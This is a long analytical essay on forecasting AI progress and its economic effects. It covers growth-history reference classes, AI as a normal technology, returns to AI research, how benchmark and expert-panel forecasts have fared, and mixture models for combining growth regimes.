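There are no economic records from 5000 BC, so figures for early growth are estimates. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) examines where these estimates come from. Many trace back to Michael Kremer's 1993 paper on long-run growth. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found almost nothing to suggest that this continued an older trend, and a single jump fits the evidence at least as well.

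Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Garfinkel that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show much. But he noted that growth kept accelerating for several centuries after 1500, when the data are better, and that a model with separate modes should fit better anyway because it has more adjustable parameters. Roodman, also replying to Garfinkel, accepted that growth may speed up in episodes, but argued that this doesn't help the sceptic much, because Hanson's episodic model predicts an even more extreme future.

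Roodman's model predicts too little output during the Industrial Revolution and too much in recent decades. He repeatedly fitted it to the data up to a given date and checked where the next figure fell in the predicted range. World output was above the 90th percentile in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and all four figures since 1990 were low in the range. If the random shocks were independent, high and low results shouldn't cluster like this.

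The second objection is that higher output no longer speeds up population growth. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve with this kind of accelerating growth to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive on that day. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half, because richer people chose to have fewer children.

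This break in the loop may explain both records. Davidson notes that in the most plausible growth models, new ideas get harder to find, so the population must grow just to keep economic growth constant. These models predict steady growth once extra output stops producing extra people, and accelerating growth if it starts producing them again. One reviewer of *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* observed that AI systems can copy themselves, so the number of people might no longer limit growth.

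An accelerationist doesn't need to trust the estimates for 5000 BC, because the forecast depends mainly on whether AI can replace human researchers and workers widely enough to restore the feedback loop.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known sceptical account of AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously. They reject the view that AI is something like a separate species, highly autonomous and possibly superintelligent.

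They distinguish invention, such as training a better language model, from innovation, which turns the model into a useful product, and diffusion, in which people and organisations change how they work to use it. A review on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell gives the example of a model that becomes a legal research tool, which law firms then have to adopt. On this view, most progress in generative AI so far has been invention, and diffusion has hardly begun.

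Electricity is the usual precedent for a delay between adopting a technology and becoming more productive with it. American factories began to install electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the big productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors instead of one central engine. A better motor in 1900 would not have shortened the delay much.

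Bottlenecks limit growth even when adoption is quick. Suppose AI does a share s of all work at no cost, the people who did that work move to the remaining work, and output needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. Output can then rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s). Automating half of all work doubles output, which adds about 3.5 points to annual growth if it takes twenty years. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* treats world growth of 20–30% a year as the mark of transformative AI. Ten years of such growth would multiply output by 6 to 14, and under these assumptions AI would have to do about 84% to 93% of all work by the end. The formula overstates the bottleneck if people can buy more of what AI makes cheap and less of everything else.

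Both sides can cite revenue figures. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is still only about 0.1% of the world economy, which fits the claim that diffusion is at an early stage. But that revenue has grown very fast, and it comes from customers who have adopted the products. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), the historian of technology Lee Vinsel nevertheless describes the adoption of generative AI as so ordinary that it is boring.

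Forecasters need to know what would count against the thesis that AI is a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor criticised readers who had moved towards their view because GPT-5 disappointed them, since one product release is too little evidence about the course of AI. By the same reasoning, one impressive release shouldn't count for much against their view. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk he published in July 2026, Narayanan said he considers the framework correct unless some discontinuity arrives, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. He added that even then no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

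### Tasks that AI can't do yet

Economists often estimate the effect of AI by listing the tasks it can do now. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Epoch AI) that this method is reasonable for predicting progress on those tasks but badly understates progress on tasks AI cannot yet do at all. Erdil expects most of the future economic gains to come from tasks in this second group.

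His main example is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add about 0.7% to output over ten years. Erdil roughly reconstructs it as follows:

1. Language models could affect about 20% of work in the United States, measured by wages.
2. Automation would be worth the cost for about 23% of that, which leaves 4.6% of all work.
3. Savings of about 30% on labour, where labour is half the cost, make those tasks about 15% cheaper, a productivity gain of about 17.6%.
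4. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives a gain of about 0.8%.

The arithmetic holds if the technology stays as it was when economists drew up the list of tasks. Erdil shows how quickly such lists go out of date. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do, and it didn't include answering questions, programming, mathematics or generating images. In 2013 the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had assumed that computers could only take over tasks for which a programmer could write down the rules. Hanson is on the cautious side here. In 2012 he asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human ability in twenty years, extrapolated from their answers, and concluded that the remaining progress would take a century or longer.

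Erdil suggests starting from the human brain, which shows that a system with certain resources can do the tasks. Developers already have enough computing power to match most of his estimates for the brain, but they lack the right algorithm. He assumes that the computation needed to find one lies somewhere between what the field has used so far, at most about 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, an upper limit for the whole of evolution, with every tenfold step equally likely. If the field's total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of those fifteen steps, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to allow for doubts about the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

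The result depends heavily on the range's upper limit. With a limit of 10⁴⁰, the same calculation gives 30%. So Erdil's method is good at showing that a forecast near zero is unreasonable, but it is much less useful for estimating the date. His criticism of task lists doesn't depend on this calculation, and it applies to both sceptics and accelerationists, because METR's time horizons also cover only tasks that AI can at least partly do.

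### When AI speeds up AI research

If AI can do the work of AI researchers, the loop that made world growth accelerate might restart inside a few companies. Whether it would depends on how much research effort each improvement takes. A simple version of the standard model of research is

growth rate of software efficiency = c × R / A^(1/r)

A is the efficiency researchers have reached, R is the research effort, c is a constant and r measures the returns to research. When r is low, each improvement makes the next one much harder to find.

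Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the developer can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes

growth rate of software efficiency = c × A^(1 − 1/r)

This is Roodman's equation with B equal to 1 − 1/r. If r is above 1, B is positive and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, progress slows down, even though AI does all the work. The table shows how long a thousandfold improvement, or ten doublings, would take if the first doubling took eight months, the pace for language models between 2012 and 2023.

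| Returns to research (r) | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 16 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 6.7 years |
| 1.2 | 11% less | 4.2 years |
| 2.0 | 29% less | 2.2 years |

A small difference in r changes the forecast greatly, and the evidence doesn't determine r precisely. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated it for several kinds of software. Their estimate was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose progress is unusually well documented, and above 1 for several others, with wide margins of error. Progress could also begin with r above 1 and slow down later as researchers use up the best ideas.

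Sceptics usually reply that research needs computing power as well as researchers. AI developers test ideas by training models, so a million extra AI researchers would be little help if they all had to wait for the same chips. In the formula, R would then stop rising with A, and the growth rate would fall as A increased.

The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this in 2025 with figures on staff and computing power at four AI developers from 2014 to 2024. When they used total research computing, staff were a good substitute for it, which would allow acceleration. But when they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two looked like near-perfect complements, which would stop the loop. Both staff and computing power grew quickly over those years, so their effects are hard to separate. Accelerationists add that better researchers would choose better experiments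 and learn more from small ones, but nobody knows how much this would help.

Even with r well above 1, fast progress in software doesn't guarantee fast economic growth, because the bottleneck formula still applies to everything AI doesn't do. A forecaster could without contradiction expect AI research to speed up sharply and world growth to rise by only a percentage point or two for several years.

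### Who chooses the comparison?

Kahneman's outside view was meant to protect forecasters from their own stories, and both sides of this argument say they are using it. Roodman's paper is subtitled *An outside view*, and Pritchett and Summers treat China as one country among many. In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman warns against arguing about which view is more "outside", since forecasts based on constant modes, accelerating growth or even colonies of bacteria could all be called outside views.

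Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued about this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson used the growth modes as his reference class. Farming and industry had transformed the world, but no small group had suddenly outgrown everyone else combined, so he doubted that one AI project would. Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works when a new case resembles the old ones about as much as they resemble each other, as with students predicting when they will finish an essay. He thought an AI that rewrites its own code was too different from farms and factories. He often compared AI to human evolution instead, because a brain about three times the size of a chimpanzee's had led to vastly greater abilities.

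Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky could use the outside view to settle which comparison was right, because that depended on how AI would work. The labels also fit Hanson poorly, since he was an extreme accelerationist compared with most growth economists but a sceptic compared with Yudkowsky.

In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people should stop using the term "outside view". It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, a method that research on forecasting supports. By 2021 people also used it for trend extrapolation, loose analogies, deferring to experts and distrusting any forecast that sounds strange. Each of these may be sensible, but the evidence for reference classes doesn't support them. Kokotajlo recommended naming the specific method instead. For example, "AI is like electricity" is an analogy with one case, while "fast growth slows down" is a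 claim about a set of cases that someone can count.

### Testing a reference class

Once a forecaster has named the reference class, the most important check is whether its cases share a mechanism with the one at hand. Countries such as China slowed partly because they were catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere. That is a reasonable model for a company adopting AI that its rivals already use, or for a laboratory copying the leaders, but a poor one for the best AI systems, whose developers have nobody ahead of them to copy. The two centuries of steady American growth came from human researchers, whose numbers grow slowly, so that record is a good guide for as long as people do most of the research.

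A forecaster should also choose the reference class before seeing what it predicts. Pritchett and Summers did this well, because they included nearly every country with enough data. Hanson had to decide how many growth modes to include after looking at the history, and using three modes gives a quite different forecast for the next one than using four. A forecaster who has already seen the predictions can report the forecasts from every class that seemed reasonable, which is more honest than reporting only one. For world growth in the 2040s, the classes in this argument give anything from under 2% a year to output that doubles every few weeks.

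A reference class needs to be large to capture exceptional cases, because they are rare. By the 3/N rule, a forecaster needs about 300 independent cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one outcome that occurs once in a hundred. Pritchett and Summers had 600 pairs of neighbouring decades, which included China, an exceptional case, but the pairs overlap and so are not all independent. Three growth modes are too few to show how much modes vary, and Roodman's model is fitted to the history of only one world.

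Finally, a forecaster can check how well the class would have predicted known outcomes, including cases picked by someone who disagrees. The table shows the results for the main classes, with the technology records from Farmer and Lafond for comparison.

| Reference class | Cases | A success | A failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth of countries | up to 142 countries | China, 2013–2023: 5.0% forecast, about 5.6% actual | China, 1991–2010: 3.7% forecast, 8.6% actual |
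| Growth modes | 3 speed-ups | World output, 1900–2000: 35-fold forecast, 37-fold actual | About 5.7% growth implied for 2020, against under 4% a year since 2000 |
| Accelerating world growth | 1 world | Most of the long record falls near the middle of the predicted range | Growth since 1990 slower than predicted |
| Costs of technologies | 53 technologies | No significant bias up to 11 years ahead | Squared errors about twice as large as the formula predicts |

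None of these records covers a period when machines did most of the research. If AI reaches that point, a forecaster will learn more from measuring r and the shortage of computing power than from adding more countries or centuries to the reference class.

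## Which kind of forecast has been closer on AI so far?

A forecast with a number and a date can eventually be checked, which makes it easier to judge than an argument about which past cases AI resembles. Since 2021, several groups have collected such forecasts about AI, and enough of the dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened.

### Early forecasts of test scores

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt asked forecasters on the site Hypermind to predict AI's scores on several benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that researchers use to compare models. One benchmark, MATH, consists of competition problems for school students, and the best model at the time solved about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by the end of June 2022 and a little over 50% by mid-2025, which Steinhardt thought surprisingly high. A Google model reached 50% at the end of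 June 2022, three years early. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, they expected 57% by the end of June 2022, and the best score was about 67%. However, image classifiers were slightly worse at resisting deliberately altered pictures than the forecasters had expected.

The Forecasting Research Institute held a much larger tournament in 2022, with 80 superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on AI.

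| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecaster who gives an event a 9% chance isn't necessarily wrong if it happens, but all four surprises here went in the same direction. If the questions were independent, the chance of all four results would be about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 under the experts', which would favour the experts by a factor of 65. But progress in language models drove all four results, so the questions were not independent. If a single surprise explains everything, only the least likely result counts, and the factor drops to about 4. The tournament is good evidence that both groups expected too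 little from AI and weaker evidence that the experts understood it better. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The institute also scored two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either one. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. However, most of the questions weren't about AI, and many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors both rules. The no-change rule would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks.

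### People who already expected fast progress

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its followers to forecast 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 people answered. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they expected much faster AI progress than the tournament's participants did. Five questions were about benchmarks. Two of those benchmarks have two starting scores because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open.

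| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

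The median forecast was almost exactly right twice, too low twice and too high once. On Cybench, some respondents reasoned from how hard the test looked instead of extrapolating from its past scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

The overestimate was on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark with the least room left for improvement. A score can't pass 100%, and flawed questions can set the real ceiling lower. Epoch AI found that all the models it had run had together solved only 87% of the SWE-bench problems, so a forecast of 88% was above even their combined result. Percentage scores distort comparisons between forecasters because there is far more room to forecast too low than too high early in a benchmark's life, and the reverse is true near the end.

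Respondents with shorter timelines gave higher benchmark forecasts but were no more accurate. The survey's forecasts were less accurate on other subjects. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and OpenAI did. The median forecast for AI companies' revenue was about half the actual figure.

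The AI Digest has run a similar survey for 2026, which it can't score until the year ends. But some forecasts for 2026 and later have already failed. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers who answer new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results, from 339 experts. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts forecast 90% or more.

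Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Over three-quarters of the experts had therefore given a figure for 2030 that AI passed more than three years early. Todd had joined the panel and in August 2025 was more optimistic than most of its members, but AI passed his forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 within months. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025. AI also reached most of the panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon at 80% success earlier than predicted.

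Todd's forecasts directly tested a mean reversion prior, judging by his explanation for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay on the faster trend or return to the older one. He therefore set many of his forecasts about halfway between the two, which is a reasonable way to shrink an unusual growth rate toward the older one, but AI stayed on the faster trend. He also underrated small gains at the bottom of the scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

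### A problem that was supposed to take decades

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions in mathematics that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, with a million dollars for each solution. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to a second, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Several groups had forecast such an event in the two years before:

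- **AI researchers, December 2024.** More than 1,000 researchers answered a survey that Todd describes. Their median date for AI solving a long-open problem of this kind was about 2054.
- **Metaculus forecasters.** The forecasting site opened Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) in October 2024. With 17 forecasters, the median was December 2035, though the question requires an AI working independently and publication in a peer-reviewed journal.
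- **Metaculus forecasters, November 2025.** On a related question, listed on the page of isinlor's *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020), 61 forecasters gave a median of September 2031 for the next solution by anyone, human or machine.
- **The expert panel, August–September 2025.** In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

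Todd himself had given it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

The panel's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are almost what a simple base rate would give. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 4% a year, which implies about a 9% chance of another solution between September 2025 and the end of 2027, and about a 19% chance by the end of 2030. The experts may have reached their figures in some other way, but the match is striking because the base rate describes human mathematicians working without much help from AI and doesn't account for how good a new kind of solver is.

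A single event that happens despite a 10% forecast is weak evidence that the forecast was bad. Bad luck is a less plausible explanation here, because the forecasts came from different people answering differently worded questions, and the median dates were 5 to 28 years too late.

Forecasting is another skill AI acquired sooner than some people expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts a 2025 disagreement about when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably reached parity with skilled forecasters on the institute's own benchmark. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete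 with the best human forecasters, but he has since changed his mind.

A separate comparison at Metaculus supports the same conclusion. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. Cowen's date looks much closer than Silver's, although four of the ten professionals finished above every individual bot.

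### Two benchmarks that began near zero

Researchers built two newer benchmarks to be hard for the models of the day. Humanity's Last Exam, which Phan and colleagues introduced in January 2025, covers many academic disciplines. The best score was 8% at the time, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% at first, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% thirteen months later.

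Odds, meaning successes divided by failures, are a fairer measure of these gains because they have no ceiling. On Humanity's Last Exam, the odds rose about 33-fold in 22 months, doubling about every four and a half months. On the Remote Labor Index, they rose about 27-fold in 13 months, doubling in less than three months on average.

Both figures probably overstate how much the models improved. Phan and colleagues kept mainly questions that leading models had got wrong. Some of those wrong answers were bad luck, so the same models would have scored somewhat higher on a second try, which is regression to the mean again. The 74.2% was also scored with tools, and the original 8% without them. On the Remote Labor Index, the jump depends heavily on one model. Anthropic's table lists about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and at that score the odds would have risen tenfold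 instead of 27-fold.

Phan and colleagues said in advance that models could plausibly pass 50% on their exam by the end of 2025. They expected rapid progress on a test they had built to be difficult, as benchmark writers often do. People write benchmarks, and ask forecasters about them, where they think AI is about to improve. Tournaments rarely cover abilities that seem stuck, so the questions that resolve are a biased sample of what AI might or might not learn to do.

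### Forecasts that came too early

People who expected fast progress have also made large errors, most famously about self-driving cars. In 2016 Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla began a small robotaxi service in one city in 2025.

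AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions, and by September 2026 five had come due. Four had failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years.
- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
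- OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code in 2025.

Hinton's forecast was about what AI could do, but the site grades it by the number of radiologists, which rose 17% in the United States between 2014 and 2023. Software can read scans well without replacing radiologists, but in his advice to hospitals Hinton assumed that replacement would quickly follow.

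The site's one successful prediction is Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet with Paul Christiano that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano had put it at 8%. Yudkowsky was closer than Christiano, and much closer than the superforecasters, but he hadn't expected it to happen. The site also selects famous, bold predictions and has AI models check its verdicts, so its 20% success rate doesn't represent everyone who expects fast progress.

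Todd is less critical of the heads of AI companies. He thinks anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

The most detailed forecast from this side is the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared its numbers with events and found that AI had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. Several predictions had come too early:

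- The scenario had AI at 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%.
- It had the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, which OpenAI reached in October.
- It assumed that AI was already speeding up research more in early 2025 than the authors now believe.

Revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario. The overall grade depends on the averaging method. The mean over individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%, though the authors consider these worse indicators. The estimate rose as more data came in, and in August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

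The *AI 2027* forecasters graded their own predictions, but they had published them in advance and reported the misses. Their error was also much smaller than the expert panel's on FrontierMath. The panel expected AI to take at least four years to reach 75%, and AI did so in about one. AI progressed at least four times as fast as the panel predicted, compared with roughly 0.8 times the pace predicted in *AI 2027*.

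In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that its authors' forecasts had been too slow on the most important part of the *AI 2027* scenario, AI speeding up AI progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up. The update translates this into a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the authors' model had given that less than a 4% chance. But METR wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and the low end of that range would not have been very surprising given the model.

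### Too low on ability, too high on use?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists expect, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics expect. Much of the record fits this view. Forecasters underestimated AI most on tests, while robotaxis, office agents and the replacement of radiologists have all taken longer than promised. In the 2025 survey, the median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and the result was about 0.6%.

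The same thing happened outside AI in the 2022 tournament. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

One explanation is the lag between invention and diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, since a company can raise a test score without waiting for others to adopt its technology. A forecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. He expects self-driving cars to spread nearly everywhere eventually, but thinks city-by-city rollout and regulation will keep their share of US ride-hailing trips below 7% in 2027. The median expert on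 the panel expected 20% by 2030.

Revenue doesn't fit the pattern, since even forecasters who were bullish about everything else underestimated it. Software has few of the obstacles that hold up cars, because a customer can start using a coding agent the same day. So the dividing line may be whether something needs permission or equipment, and benchmarks need neither.

The evidence on everyday use at work is harder to interpret, because the panel may have underestimated the level of use while overestimating its growth. Todd reports that most panel members expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025 and that the actual figure was 5.7%. But according to Murphy and colleagues, the panel had seen a starting value of 2%, and economists later revised the figure for November 2024 to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the midpoint is right and the later figure uses the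 same measure, use grew by about 40% in a year, while the panel had expected it to double.

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on the overall economy's output or employment by now. Todd, who agreed with them, says the effect has been small. The cautious forecasters did well here, although the forecast was easy because large economies seldom change quickly.

The pattern also confounds what was forecast with who forecast it. Most of the underestimates come from panels and surveys, which report the middle of a group's estimates. Most of the overestimates about products come from individual executives and scientists, who become famous for bold claims and sometimes have something to sell. A fair test would ask the same people about both test scores and use, and the 2025 survey comes closest. Its respondents guessed too low on two benchmarks and far too low on revenue, but too high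 on a third benchmark and on public concern. These results are too mixed to support a simple rule.

### What the long-range forecasts say now

The most important questions have hardly begun to resolve. The next batch from the 2022 tournament, due in 2030, includes whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so it doesn't yet show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

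The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the expert panel's views from April and May 2026. The question was about a commercial AI system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

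People often quote 2050 without the condition that it happens this century. Under the same condition, the experts' quartiles were 2039 and 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until after 2050. This is approximate because it combines medians from two questions.

The panel hadn't answered this question before, so nobody can say how its dates have moved. Nine months earlier, though, it had rated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between the two surveys, the average expert's rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small given how inaccurate the panel's mathematics forecasts were already proving. The latest survey also closed in May, four months before the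 Navier–Stokes solution.

Other forecasts have shifted more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. Their median date for the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event, was 2116. The gap of almost seventy years between the two wordings suggests that many respondents don't have a settled date in mind.

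Wording has also caused confusion about the expert panel's forecasts. Murphy and colleagues first wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what panel members would say in 2030, so the 23% is the share of the panel that experts expect to choose "rapid". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now carries a correction. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

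Forecasts built on trends give earlier dates. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which estimates how much computation AI would need to match people at long tasks, had a median of 2036 for transformative AI when its inputs continued past trends, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Epoch AI's staff didn't treat that as their considered view.

The *AI 2027* authors have changed their forecasts the most. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained the move to mid-2028 in April 2026, and in August the median moved to November 2027. Since METR's report, all the *AI 2027* authors have expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately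 slow down. That forecast can be checked within thirteen months. Its milestone is narrower than the panel's, but a company that reached it would make the panel's date of 2050 much harder to defend.

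## How can both expectations go into one forecast?

Todd set many of his forecasts about halfway between AI's faster recent trend and its older, slower one, although neither trend led to a figure in the middle. He could instead have kept both trends in the forecast and given each a probability. Statisticians call this a mixture, and a forecaster can build one in five steps:

1. Name a few growth regimes, meaning paths that growth might follow, such as a quick return to normal or several more years at today's pace.
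2. Give each regime a weight, which is its probability, using base rates and any knowledge of what drives or limits growth.
3. Work out the level that each regime leads to, and combine the levels.
4. Adjust the weights by Bayes' rule when new figures arrive.
5. Write down in advance which figures would change the weights, and by how much.

Official scenarios are useful for the first step. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups its scenarios by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents four OECD scenarios and treats all of them as plausible. But a plausible scenario could have a probability of 5% or 50%, so a forecaster still has to assign weights.

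The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* includes probabilities for its scenarios. Economists gave a 47% chance to moderate AI progress by 2030 and 14% to rapid progress, which leaves 39% for slow progress. They also forecast that by 2050 the American economy would grow 2% a year if progress is slow, 2.8% if moderate and 3.5% if rapid, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Weighting these growth rates by the probabilities gives 2.6%, close to the 2.5% that the study's median respondent forecast directly.

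These growth rates are so similar that the averaging method hardly matters. After 24 years at each rate, the economy would be 1.6, 1.9 or 2.3 times as large, and the rapid scenario would account for 17% of the average level, not much more than its 14% weight. For AI companies, growth rates differ much more between regimes.

### Three regimes over three years

Suppose a company's revenue has been tripling every year. The weights in this table are invented for illustration.

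| Regime | Growth in years 1, 2 and 3 | Multiple after three years | Weight | Contribution to the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden slowdown | 1.3×, 1.3×, 1.3× | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Gradual fade | 3×, 2×, 1.5× | 9 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Steady tripling | 3×, 3×, 3× | 27 | 0.2 | 5.4 |

The mean multiple is about 9.9, and steady tripling accounts for 55% of it despite being the least likely regime. The median is 9. It is close to the mean only because the fade's multiple happens to be.

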